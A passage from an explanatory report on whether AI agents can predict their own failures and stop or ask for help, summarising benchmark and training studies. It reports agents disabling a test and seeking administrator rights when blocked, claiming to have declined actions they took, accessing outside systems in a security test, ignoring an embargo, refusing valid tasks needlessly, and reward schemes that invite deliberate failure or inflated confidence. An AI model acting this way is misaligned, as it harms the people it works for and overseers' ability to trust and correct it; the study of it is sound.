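Newer models are still often overconfident, though no longer always. *AgentTime* (2026) asked models to estimate their own scores on ProgramBench, which grades software with hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by 20 percentage points on average and gave themselves high scores even on tasks they had failed. GPT-5.6 Sol was also too optimistic, and on several runs it estimated a score in the mid-90s when its true score was below 50%.

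Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its score, typically by more than ten points, but it could still greatly overestimate its score when a task went badly. On one large project, both it and GPT-5.6 Sol recognized that the work had gone badly and guessed about 70%, but their actual scores were 7% and 14.5%. An office can correct for a model that usually guesses ten points too low, but that correction doesn't help in the rare case when the model guesses more than 50 points too high.

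Smaller models are worse at predicting, before they start a task, whether they will succeed. *Blind Spots* (2026), an October test on command-line tasks, found that GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 to 15 percentage points and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38 to 41. All the models lowered their forecasts on the harder of two benchmarks, but by less than their success rates fell. This is another problem for replacing a strong agent with a weaker one that knows its limits.

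The gap between predicted and actual success was largest in Khaitan and colleagues' test on open mathematical problems. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra predicted it would resolve 62% of them but resolved about 10%. Although its AUROC was 0.71, its Brier score was 0.35, worse than the roughly 0.09 it would have scored by predicting 10% every time.

Part of this gap probably comes from how the model picked the problems. It selected those it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of solving, which favours problems whose difficulty it underestimated. An agent that chooses its own work from a long list of tasks would have the same bias, even if its forecasts were well calibrated for the list as a whole.

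Results are better when models judge work they have just finished. In *Confidence Comes from Experience*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested four models, the newest of which was Gemini 3.5 Flash from May. This table gives the range of AUROCs for the confidence the models stated at the end of a task.

| Tasks | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated science experiments | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Fixing bugs in software (SWE-bench Verified) | 0.70 | 0.83 |
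| Using simulated apps (AppWorld) | 0.58 | 0.83 |

Some of these figures approach or exceed 0.9, so agents are not always poor at distinguishing failures from successes. Discrimination was weakest on AppWorld, where failed runs tend to show no visible errors. Zhang and colleagues describe an agent that orders groceries and gets a success message for every action but leaves out the delivery slot, so the delivery date defaults to the same day. Abstention would be most valuable on tasks with silent failures like this one, where agents also have the least evidence that something is wrong.

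### Does a reviewer share the agent's blind spots?

If an agent misses an error because it does not know a tax rule, a reviewer built on the same model will probably miss it too. This is a serious objection to relying on an agent's own forecasts, and checking whether several models agree may not overcome it. Kaddour and colleagues sorted the forecasts that three models made before starting work into predicted successes and predicted failures. All three models agreed on 87% of tasks, but their shared prediction was correct for only 13% of those tasks.

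This result is weaker evidence for shared blind spots than it seems. Gemini 3 Pro's forecasts averaged 99%, so when the three models agreed, they almost always predicted success. The models succeeded on only 22% to 35% of the tasks, so three overconfident models with unrelated errors would also have agreed often and been mostly wrong. If all three had predicted failure every time, they would have agreed on every task and each would have been right 65% to 78% of the time, without using any information about the tasks. When the models looked for bugs, they agreed on 44% of tasks and 38% of the agreements were correct, but part of that change comes from lower forecasts overall. The result does show that agreement between models is no reason to accept work if all of them are overconfident.

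Better evidence comes from experiments that give the same errors to different reviewers. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had written them. The models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if it was their own, even after accounting for how lenient each model was and how convincing its errors were. The study tested only single answers, but agents may well show the same bias when they judge their own patches or payments.

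Repeating a check does not help with errors that the checker always misses. Suppose a checker accepts 30% of faulty results. If its mistakes were independent, three checks would let through only 2.7%. But if it always accepts a fifth of the faulty results and accepts each of the others 12.5% of the time, one check still lets through 30%, three let through 20.2%, and no number of checks can bring this below 20%. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) analyses this limit and notes that a checker can be excellent on random errors but poor on those its own model tends to make.

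A reviewer model from another developer misses partly different problems. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), two reviews by the same model shared 52% of their findings, compared with 37% to 46% for reviews by different models. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found less overlap among Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. When these models checked agents' work against a list of requirements, their mistakes overlapped by 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks.

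A different model is not necessarily a better reviewer, though. Kaddour and colleagues had GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro review each other's patches on 25 tasks. GPT-5.2-Codex was harsher on Gemini's patches than on its own, but Gemini was more generous to GPT's patches than to its own. Both were overconfident in every case, and neither was better at telling good patches from bad ones when the other model had written them.

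Tests and tools are a stronger answer, because their results do not depend on the model's own judgment. The reviewers in the study by Kaddour and colleagues could not run the patches, as a programmer normally would. Running the code might have revealed the missing output field that the ordinary reviewer overlooked. An invoice agent could check the amount against the purchase order and the account number against the supplier's record. But a test covers only what somebody thought to check, as with the grocery order and its success messages.

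Independent checks can also improve the forecasts. Zhang and colleagues gave models a record of how often they had succeeded on similar tasks. The record was still useful when another model graded the past work with only 91% accuracy. When the models graded their own work, the record was worse than one with no grades, because they marked confident failures as successes and so hid the mistakes the record was meant to reveal.

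An independent checker may also need replacing as agents improve. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) tested the same checker on different models and found that it missed a larger share of a stronger model's errors because they were subtler. An office that upgrades its invoice agent would therefore have to remeasure how many errors its checker catches.

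## Do agents stop or ask for help when they should?

An agent that suspects something is wrong still has to act on the suspicion. Suppose an invoice names a supplier that appears twice in the office's records, with different bank accounts. An agent might miss the duplicate and pay the wrong account, notice the duplicate but guess which account to pay, or pay first and mention the duplicate in its report. All three can misdirect the payment, but each needs a different fix. The first agent has to get better at recognizing problems, the second has to stop when it recognizes one, and the third has to check before it pays.

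### Why a test must count needless stops too

An agent that refuses all work gets a perfect score on a test where every task contains a reason to stop. In most benchmarks no task contains one, so an agent loses nothing by never stopping. Liu and colleagues avoided both problems in July 2026 by building their tasks in pairs. The two versions of a task use the same simulated apps and differ in one detail, so the agent should carry out one version and refuse or ask a question about the other. For example, an agent has to clean up a temporary folder, but in one version the files have a tag that forbids deleting them.

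An agent passes a pair only if it handles both versions correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores zero. One that stops at random with probability a, regardless of the version, passes a(1 − a) of the pairs, which is at most 25%.

The agent also has to tell the user that it is stopping. An agent that quietly does nothing fails the pair, because nobody would know that the task still needs attention.

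### Results on 263 pairs of tasks

Liu and colleagues tested 17 models on 263 pairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro got the most pairs correct, at 59.5%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%, and the average was 45.7%. On average, the models carried out 80.6% of the tasks they should have done but properly abstained on only 59.1% of those they should not have done. Each model attempted each task once, so differences of a few points mean little. All the leading developers have since released newer models.

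The two leaders reached the same score in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 abstained on 79.0% of the tasks that called for it, but also on 18.8% of those that did not. The corresponding figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro were 65.4% and about 6% (the latter derived from the paper's other statistics). Half of the benchmark's tasks call for abstention. The share is likely to be much smaller in an office, which would make needless abstentions matter more. The next table assumes a share of 5%.

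| Per 100 tasks, five of which call for a stop | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Justified stops | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Missed stops | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Needless stops | 18 | 5 |

On these figures, Claude Opus 4.7 is the better choice only if a missed stop is roughly 20 times as bad as an escalation. An office that looked only at the share of correct pairs would have no reason to prefer either.

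Under the normal model used for agent B, the same statistics correspond to an AUROC of about 0.93 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.7, both below the 0.965 that agent B needed. The comparison is rough because agent B had to predict its own failures, while these models had to spot a planted problem.

Models spotted some kinds of problem much more easily than others. They got 67% of pairs right when the problem was a missing tool, but only 28% when it was conflicting evidence. When instructions contradicted themselves, models abstained correctly 41% of the time, but they carried out 90% of the matching tasks with consistent instructions. In one case of conflicting evidence, location records put a user in two places about 7 km apart within ten minutes, too far to have walked. None of the models examined questioned this. Some ran a checking tool that compared only the times, then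 reported that the data had passed.

The models also did not become more careful when their actions would change something. They abstained correctly on 58.5% of such tasks, compared with 61.8% of tasks that required only a report. Under Chow's rule, an agent should require more confidence before acting when a mistake would do more harm.

### Does a more capable model stop more reliably?

Liu and colleagues found little sign that skill at tasks brings skill at stopping, so buying the most capable agent may not be enough for an office. Of the 17 models, 15 were slightly less likely to abstain correctly on one half of a pair when they carried out the other half, though most of these correlations were too weak to rule out chance. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, got 49.7% of pairs right, about the same as GPT-5.4 at 48.7%.

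Newer versions of a model were not always better. Between the generations tested, Claude and Gemini models improved mainly by abstaining correctly more often. DeepSeek V4 Pro carried out more tasks than its predecessor but abstained correctly on fewer. It was hardly any better or worse at telling the two versions of a task apart, but it was more likely to act. A deployer can correct this with instructions if someone notices it, but it would look like progress on a test that scores only completed tasks.

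A weaker agent could therefore be better at stopping than a stronger one, as the case for agent B requires. For the same reason, an office has to measure stopping separately for each model it considers.

### Stopping after the damage

In the flight example from Liu and colleagues, the traveller's conditions for the new booking contradicted each other. An agent could have worked this out from the instructions alone, but seven of the models cancelled the old flight before pointing it out.

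In a related example, the agent receives consistent instructions to cancel the outbound flight and book a window seat on the next departure. If that departure has no window seat left, the agent can't learn this from the instructions, however carefully it reads them, so it has to look up the available seats before it cancels anything. In both examples, a safe agent does all the reading and checking it can before the first step it cannot undo.

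An agent that stops late can cost the office more than one that never stops, because the office pays for the damage and for someone's time to deal with it. An honest report from the agent may still let someone limit the damage.

In 115 runs, or 2.6% of those that called for abstention, the agent took the action or delivered the work but told the user it had declined. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did this in about a tenth of the runs in which the task was to change something. A clerk who believes that the agent declined to make a payment has no reason to check whether the payment was made.

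An outcome can also look safe by luck. Three models tried to transfer $5 million from a personal account that held less than $5,000, and the simulated bank rejected the transfers. An office that judged its agent by the absence of losses would not learn from this what the agent does when the balance is sufficient.

### Gaps that appear only during the work

The paired tasks each contain one planted problem. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, which the company Scale AI published in April 2026, contains 300 software and database tasks with three to five gaps in each. A gap may be a missing detail, an ambiguous request or a contradiction. In one database task, the agent must count the "quick" pit stops in motor races without being told what counts as quick. Agents can ask questions through a tool called ask_human. A language model plays the human and supplies the missing detail if the question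 targets one of the gaps. Otherwise, it replies that the question is irrelevant.

The designers chose details that an agent could not guess or look up. They kept a task only if models almost never solved it without the tool and at least one model usually solved it when every gap was filled.

Most of the gaps become visible only once the agent starts work. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the task description. An office therefore can't rely on the agent to list its questions at the start.

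The benchmark's score again penalizes both kinds of error. If P is the share of an agent's questions that hit a gap, and R is the share of gaps it resolves by asking, then

score = 2PR / (P + R)

An agent that resolves four out of five gaps by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80% and a precision of 8%, so its score, the harmonic mean of the two, is only 14.5%.

The score doesn't depend on the stakes, however. An agent with an R of 90% and a P of 20% would score about 33%, close to GPT-5.4's 32% on the database tasks, where its R was 23% and its P was 54%. If a wrong guess would corrupt a payroll, an office would prefer the agent with the higher R, even though it asks more unnecessary questions.

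The next table shows how often four models solved a task in at least one of three attempts, first with all the necessary information given upfront and then when they had to decide whether to ask for what was missing.

| | Solved with every gap filled | Solved when the agent must ask | Gaps resolved (R) | Questions on target (P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database tasks** | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |
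| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% |
| **Software tasks** | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 9% | 35% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 5% | 36% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67% | 1% | 27% | 52% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67% | 2% | 24% | 57% |

The models could do the work, so nearly all of the drop comes from failing to ask the right questions. The drop looks steep partly because an agent has to resolve every gap to solve the task. If an agent has a 61% chance of asking about each gap, independently of the others, it will ask about all four in only 14% of attempts.

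The tasks had nearly four gaps on average. The GPT models asked between one and two questions per task, while Claude Opus 4.6 asked more than four. The GPT models mostly formed a wrong belief and worked from it, apparently without noticing that anything was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that a database task was impossible, then submitted an answer anyway.

These figures are now well out of date. In early December 2026, Muse Wonder led the *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard with 79.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3% and Grok 4.7 with 76.0%. The scores appear to use the same measure of success in three attempts. However, Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38% on the leaderboard, compared with 24% in the April paper, so the two sets of results are not strictly comparable. Within the leaderboard, the best models solve about twice as many tasks as Claude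 Opus 4.6.

The leading models now succeed about as often when they have to ask for missing information as GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did when given all of it, which was 77% to 87% of the time across both kinds of task. The leaders might do better with full information too, so having to ask may still lower their success rate. Two thirds of the tasks are public, and some of the gain may come from developers training on similar ones. Training can help, since in the paper's own experiment it improved both a smaller model's questions and its success rate.

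Progress has been uneven. Gemini 4 Carbon, which had the best net score on factual questions in November, solved only 50% of these tasks. Models seem to need partly separate skills to decline questions when they don't know the answer and to notice that a specification is incomplete.

### Carrying on after seeing the evidence

Agents that fail to stop have often already seen a reason to. In some of the tasks that Liu and colleagues built, the agent can discover the problem only by using a tool, for example by reading a file that contains a warning. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, the warning sign had already appeared in a tool's output, and the agent continued anyway. In another 23%, the agent didn't look far enough to find the sign. In the remaining 3%, the agent acted before the sign was visible.

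In *Knowing When to Stop* (October 2026), Chen, Zhao and colleagues measured how long agents carry on. They added faults to the agent's working environment in 102 software repair tasks. Six of the faults were lasting barriers that only outside help could remove, such as a source folder that the agent had no permission to change. For each fault, they specified what an agent had to see before the evidence was sufficient. For the locked folder, the agent had to have an edit refused and also either see who owned the files or have an attempt to change the permissions refused.

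Eight models had up to 80 steps for each task. When they met a lasting barrier, they collected sufficient evidence in 98.6% of runs, after seven or eight steps on average. They then made about 39 more tool calls. A third of the runs used all 80 steps, although the agents could have stopped at any time by submitting their work and saying they had not verified it.

In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash had enough evidence by step 5 that a folder was locked. It kept retrying the edit, tried to gain administrator rights, and disabled the test that its repair was supposed to pass. In runs with lasting barriers, every unsafe request that Chen and colleagues detected came after the agent had enough evidence of the barrier. Gemini 3.5 Flash made at least one such request in 18% of its runs with lasting barriers. Persistence is therefore a safety problem as well as a waste of computing time, because an agent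 that has run out of legitimate options may try illegitimate ones.

Liu and colleagues conclude that agents that continue past a warning sign have usually noticed it and failed to comply. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because a model can receive a sign in a tool's output without understanding it. The models also received the location records, and none of them mentioned the impossible journey. A refused edit is much harder to misread, so the results of Chen and colleagues are better evidence that agents knowingly continue.

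The strongest evidence comes from agents that state the problem themselves and continue anyway. For example, GPT-5.4 wrote that a file was confidential and under embargo, then produced the analysis that the restriction prohibited. Such cases show that recognising a problem is not enough to make an agent stop, but Liu and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how common the behaviour is.

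In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems during four cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic judged that the models tended to discount or misread evidence that their environment was real. One model stopped when it realized this, but in most reruns it continued. An agent may therefore miss a reason to stop because it interprets the evidence in whichever way lets it continue the task.

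### Giving the agent a way to hand back work

Chen and colleagues repeated every run with an extra tool that files a request for human help and ends the run. They told the agents to use the tool for lasting problems the agents could not fix themselves. The table covers runs in which the barrier was lasting and the agent collected enough evidence.

| After sufficient evidence | Without the tool | With the tool |
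|---|---|---|
| Further tool calls, on average | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Runs that ended within ten steps | 20.3% | 45.7% |
| Runs that reached the limit | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Runs with an unsafe request | 3.9% | 0.7% |

The agents took as long to collect the evidence as before, so the change affected what they did with it. Much of their persistence was therefore easy to remove. But since the tool came with an instruction, the experiment can't show whether the tool or the instruction made the difference.

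The effect depended on the model. Kimi K2.5 reached the limit in most runs without the tool, but much less often with it. The GPT-5.6 models had never reached the limit, and they stopped even sooner with the tool. Qwen3-Coder-30B used the tool in only 20% of runs with lasting barriers, so the researchers added a monitor that detected the telltale pattern of errors and prompted the model to review what it could still do. On a separate set of tasks, the monitor raised requests for help from 16% to 43% of blocked runs. When the model asked for help, a script removed the barrier and let the model continue. With the monitor, the model solved 22% of the blocked tasks, compared with 8% without it, and did about as well as before on tasks with no barrier.

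The tool caused few needless stops. In 1,632 runs with temporary faults, which cleared after one or two failed attempts, agents handed back a task they could have continued 10 times, and GPT-5.6 Terra accounted for nine of those. When agents asked for help, they nearly always described the barrier clearly, but in more than a third of requests they were vague about what they had already done.

Instructions alone can also make agents stop more often, whether or not they should. Liu and colleagues added a paragraph to three models' prompts telling them to check whether each request was clear, consistent and achievable, and to refuse or ask if it was not.

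| | Abstained when they should | Abstained when they should not | Pairs correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44% | 5% | 40% |
| with the instruction | 75% | 12% | 63% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43% | 8% | 37% |
| with the instruction | 67% | 10% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79% | 19% | 59% |
| with the instruction | 93% | 41% | 51% |

The instruction helped the two models that had been too ready to act, but it made Claude Opus 4.7, which was already cautious, refuse two fifths of the tasks it should have done. Under the normal model, the AUROC of Gemini 3 Flash rose from about 0.85 to 0.91. Claude Opus 4.7's AUROC stayed at about 0.89, so the instruction only moved its threshold.

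Even the gains may be overstated, because the researchers wrote the instruction knowing what kinds of problem the test contained. A milder sentence, which an office might write without that knowledge, raised Gemini 3 Flash to 56% and lowered Claude Opus 4.7 to 56%. An office should therefore count how often an agent stops unnecessarily before telling it to be more careful.

### When the agent lacks the ability

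All these tests use a deliberately added reason to stop, whereas agent B's case depends on the agent recognizing its own lack of ability. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* even uses tasks that models can solve with full information, to keep lack of ability from affecting the results.

The tasks with missing or broken tools were among the easiest for the models, but success on them doesn't show that an agent can tell when it lacks the skill for a task. An agent can see that a tool is missing from its list, or get an error message when one fails, but it has no such list of its skills.

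Many failures in the experiment by Chen and colleagues came from lack of ability: the models failed between 28% and 57% of the repair tasks before the researchers added any faults. Handing back those tasks would have been the kind of abstention that could make up for a lower success rate. But the instruction reserved the help tool for problems with the environment, so it did not encourage agents to use the tool when a repair was too hard for them.

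Poor results on these tests are still a bad sign. An agent that ignores a rejected edit will probably not stop when it has only a vague doubt about its own work. Good results are less informative, because an agent can respond to every error message and still not notice mistakes that don't trigger one.

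## Can agents be trained or built to recognize failure better?

An agent might learn to notice mistakes that trigger no error message if its training rewarded it for predicting them, but the usual training does not. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, receives a numerical reward for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat what earned high rewards. If only success earns a reward, training encourages guessing, just as accuracy benchmarks do.

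Developers can change the training reward, or they can add external software that stops the agent regardless of its confidence. Since rescaling already corrects average confidence easily, training is worthwhile mainly if it improves discrimination.

### A reward for honest confidence

Suppose an agent states a confidence c between 0 and 1 along with its work, and Y is 1 if the work succeeds and 0 if it fails. The Brier reward is

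1 − (c − Y)²

If the true chance of success is p, the agent receives 1 − (1 − c)² with probability p and 1 − c² with probability 1 − p. Its expected reward is

p[1 − (1 − c)²] + (1 − p)(1 − c²) = 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

Only the last term depends on c, and this penalty is zero when c equals p. The agent therefore does best by reporting its true chance of success. With a 70% chance, it averages 0.79 if it reports 70% and 0.70 if it reports 100%.

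However, this reward can encourage an agent to fail on purpose. If an agent succeeds with probability p and reports its confidence honestly, its expected reward is 1 − p(1 − p), which equals 1 for both certain success and certain failure. An agent with an even chance of fixing a bug expects 0.75 for an honest attempt, but it could get 1 by submitting an empty file and reporting 0% confidence.

Adding one point for success removes the trap, because the expected total becomes

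p + 1 − p(1 − p) = 1 + p²

| True chance of success | Brier reward alone | With a point for success |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 0.84 | 1.04 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 80% | 0.84 | 1.64 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 2.00 |

If the added reward for success were only half a point, an agent would still score higher on average by deliberately failing than by attempting any task it had less than a 50% chance of completing.

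The combined reward is also higher when an agent's confidence better discriminates between successes and failures. On the ten invoices from the earlier example, an agent that reported 80% every time would average 1.64 per invoice. An agent that reported the confidence figures in the first table would average 1.68, and one that knew exactly which two invoices it would get wrong would average 1.80.

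### What the combined reward achieved on questions

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained models with this reward (minus the constant 1) and called the method RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). Their paper, *Beyond Binary Rewards*, warns that earlier methods, which rewarded calibration alone, could lead models to deliberately give wrong answers with zero confidence.

They also show that not every proper scoring rule is safe. The logarithmic score penalizes a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so the penalty has no upper limit. If a developer added one point for success to this score, a model with less than about a 65% chance of success would score higher on average by failing on purpose and predicting that failure with certainty than by making an honest attempt.

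The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, a small and now old model, on questions that require facts from two paragraphs. The researchers had removed one or both of those paragraphs in two thirds of the questions. The model reasoned, answered, analysed its own uncertainty and then stated its confidence. The table compares it with an ordinarily trained model, both alone and paired with a second model trained to predict when the first was right.

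| | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Same kind of questions as in training** | | | |
| Ordinary training | 63% | 0.50 | 37 points |
| Ordinary training and a second model | 63% | 0.66 | 7 points |
| RLCR | 62% | 0.69 | 3 points |
| **Six other sets of questions** | | | |
| Ordinary training | 54% | 0.50 | 46 points |
| Ordinary training and a second model | 54% | 0.58 | 24 points |
| RLCR | 56% | 0.68 | 21 points |

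Calibration became almost perfect on familiar questions, with very little loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar questions, stated confidence was still off by 21 points on average, so an office could not apply a 95% threshold to it directly.

It is less clear that the new reward caused the gain in discrimination. On the familiar questions, the average probability the ordinarily trained model gave to the words in its answer had an AUROC of 0.72, without extra training. Its AUROC fell to 0.60 on the other sets, where RLCR did better. In a separate experiment on mathematics, the second model reached 0.78 and RLCR reached 0.67. At an AUROC of 0.7, agent B was never the cheapest option.

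Much of the improvement in calibration came from the reward rather than the written analysis. Asking the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its calibration error only from 37 to 34 points, while the RLCR model reached 9 points even without the analysis. Researchers still build on this reward, for example in *RL-ARC* (October 2026).

### Scoring each step by how the task ends

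An agent's individual steps are hard to grade because different actions may lead to success. Hathidara instead had agents state, at every step, their confidence that the whole task would eventually succeed, and scored each estimate against the final outcome. When the agent trains on live tasks, it attempts each one six times, and the result of each attempt serves as the label for all its steps.

The agent was again a small Qwen model, working in three text-based simulated environments. The first results come from recorded runs. The last column of the table shows how well a formula could predict success from only the step number and the length of the model's output.

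| | AUROC before training | After training | Step number and length alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household chores (ALFWorld) | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Text adventure games (TextWorld) | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Online shopping (WebShop) | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

In two of the three environments, the formula predicted success better than the trained agent did. A run that has already gone on for a long time is likely to fail, and an office can count steps without special training. But the agent also learned something that step number and length don't explain. After Hathidara removed their contribution to its confidence, the AUROC was still between 0.63 and 0.81, compared with roughly 0.5 before training.

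Six ways of rewarding confidence, including the logarithmic score, gave similar results on the shopping tasks. The trap could not arise there because the outcomes were already recorded and the agent could not fail on purpose.

On live household tasks, training cut calibration error from 42 points to between 5 and 12, depending on the version of the reward. Much of the improvement came from the agent learning how rarely it succeeds. Its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, and only about 6% of steps belonged to successful attempts.

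Two of the four versions also included a small bonus for confidence near 50%, to keep reported confidence from collapsing to 0 or 100%. With that bonus, the Brier reward no longer favours complete honesty, since an agent certain to fail would get the highest reward by reporting about 14% confidence. These two versions ended with calibration errors of about 11 points, compared with 5 for the other two.

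Discrimination improved less, with the AUROC over the first three steps rising from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, 34% to 44% still belonged to failed attempts, down from 51% before training. Training did not reduce the agent's success rate, which stayed at about 20%.

### Hard tasks and failing attempts

An agent can get a high AUROC just by identifying which tasks are hard, for example by giving low confidence to every foreign invoice. A routing rule would do nearly as well, and neither would catch the occasional domestic invoice that the agent gets wrong.

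Hathidara therefore also compared successful and failed attempts at the same task. On the household tasks, the AUROC for this comparison was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 after it, and no version of the reward produced a detectable gain. The comparison used 7 to 13 tasks, so a modest improvement could have gone undetected.

The agent learned to recognize hard tasks sooner. Before training, its confidence at the first step, when it had not yet seen the result of any action, was nearly uninformative, with an AUROC of 0.56. After training, the AUROC was between 0.64 and 0.70. But the training would not have helped an office that assigned the agent only the half of the tasks with the highest early confidence, because the agent succeeded on about 36% of those tasks before training and 35% to 36% after it.

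In the text adventures, the agent did get better at telling a failing attempt from a successful one during the first few steps, though the gain disappeared over the whole run. This ability would let the agent start again when only the current attempt is going badly, provided it has not yet done anything irreversible. If the task itself is too hard, somebody else has to do it.

A larger, 14-billion-parameter model improved less on the household tasks, and the live shopping results were inconclusive because the agent so rarely succeeded. None of these environments resembles an accounts office, and frontier agents may benefit either more or less from this training.

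### Training a model to ask better questions

Training can also reward a model for asking for help when it needs it. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 32B on tasks with necessary information removed. The model earned 0.3 points for each question about a missing piece of information and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. At the end of the task, it also earned a reward equal to the share of missing pieces it had identified, but nothing for completing the task.

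With these numbers, finding a new gap in a task with four gaps earns 0.3 plus 0.25, or 0.55 points, so a question is worth asking whenever it has more than about a 15% chance of hitting a gap. That low threshold suits work in which a wrong guess does much more harm than an unnecessary question. To make the model ask only when a question is more likely than not to be useful, a developer would have to raise the penalty to 0.55.

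The researchers trained one version on 120 database tasks and another on 120 software tasks, and tested them on 30 new tasks of each type. Both versions asked more relevant questions, found more of the gaps and solved more tasks. Each version also improved on the other type of task, though by less than on its own.

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general ability to detect uncertainty it cannot resolve alone. The transfer supports this, but part of it has a simpler explanation. Every task in both sets contained three to five gaps, and the same simulated person answered the questions, so the model could have learned that something is always missing and that asking helps. Testing the trained model on complete tasks would show whether it asks needlessly. The training also requires someone to know where the gaps are, which is easy when the researchers made them and much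 harder when the gap is in the model's own skill.

### Checks that ignore the agent's confidence

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian built their three triggers for a pause into a software layer that intercepts each action before it takes effect. It checks for missing inputs, an unconfirmed state and missing authorization. To check authorization, a separate model reads the conversation but cannot see the agent's reasoning, so faulty reasoning by the agent is less likely to mislead it.

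They tested the layer on 144 simulated requests in staff administration and server management. The agent was supposed to pause on 120 and carry out the other 24. Each pair of figures in the table gives the share of hazardous requests blocked, then the share of safe requests carried out.

| | No safety instruction | Instruction only | Instruction and checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53%, 79% | 83%, 4% | 90%, 92% |
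| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62%, 29% | 76%, 8% | 90%, 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80%, 46% | 82%, 63% | 91%, 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51%, 92% | 63%, 83% | 88%, 75% |

Across all seven models tested, the checks blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous requests and let 75% to 92% of safe ones through. The models differed far more without the checks, so an office that expects to replace its agent would benefit from having them.

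The comparison somewhat favors the checks. Agents with no safety instruction were told to proceed efficiently and not delay. Unlike agents with only the safety instruction, agents with the checks had an extra sentence telling them not to ask again once the user had confirmed. That sentence may account for some of GPT-4o's recovery from 4% to 92%. There were also only 24 safe requests, so each one shifts the result by about four percentage points.

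False alarms would be common in ordinary use. If five requests in 100 were hazardous, the checks would catch four or five of them and obstruct between 8 and 24 of the other 95. According to the paper, the checks missed some hazardous requests because the agents stopped on their own before trying any action, so the checks never ran. Those cases probably did little damage, but they left no record of why the agent stopped.

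Somebody also has to specify the required fields and approvals for every tool, which is manageable for a payroll system with a few operations but a serious burden for a company with hundreds. More importantly for agent B, the checks do not detect a lack of ability, so a payment that applies the wrong tax rule could pass all three.

### Permission to quit

The easiest measure is to tell an agent that it may stop. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models, all since superseded, on 144 risky tasks with incomplete instructions. One prompt only allowed the agent to quit. Another listed situations in which it had to quit, such as when it could not rule out harm from any available action. A researcher who did not know the benchmark wrote this list, which makes it a fairer test than an instruction tailored to the tasks.

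Another model graded safety from 0 to 3. Permission alone raised the average score by 0.17, and the explicit rules raised it by 0.39.

| Safety score | Ordinary prompt | Permission to quit | Rules for quitting | Tasks quit under the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.02 | 1.47 | 2.23 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 1.28 | 1.87 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.80 | 1.77 | 2.13 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 1% |

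In one task, an agent had to send a user's entire Bitcoin balance to an address saved in a note, but the note contained two addresses. The agent with permission to quit noticed the ambiguity but sent the money to the first address. The agent with explicit rules stopped and asked. Chen and colleagues gave agents the tool and the instruction together, and this result suggests that the instruction mattered at least as much as the tool in their experiment.

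GPT-5 was almost as safe as Claude 4 Sonnet while quitting a sixth as often, because it handled more of the tasks safely in the first place. An office would usually prefer GPT-5.

The paper reports almost no loss of helpfulness, but its grading made that result likely. Quitting a risky, ambiguous task earned 2 out of 3 for helpfulness, and a dangerous action earned 0. An agent that quit every such task could score 2, higher than any model scored, without completing anything. All the tasks were risky, so the experiment also could not measure needless quitting on routine work, which rose sharply when Liu and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 a similar instruction.

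### Does a rewarded report stay honest?

A reward for accurate reports works only as well as the judge that grades them. If an agent can make faulty work pass the tests, a combined reward for success and calibration teaches it to report high confidence in that work. Its confidence would accurately predict whether the judge will accept the work rather than whether the work is correct. Rewarding coverage as well gives the agent a direct reason to overstate its confidence, since it would earn more reward by keeping tasks it should hand back.

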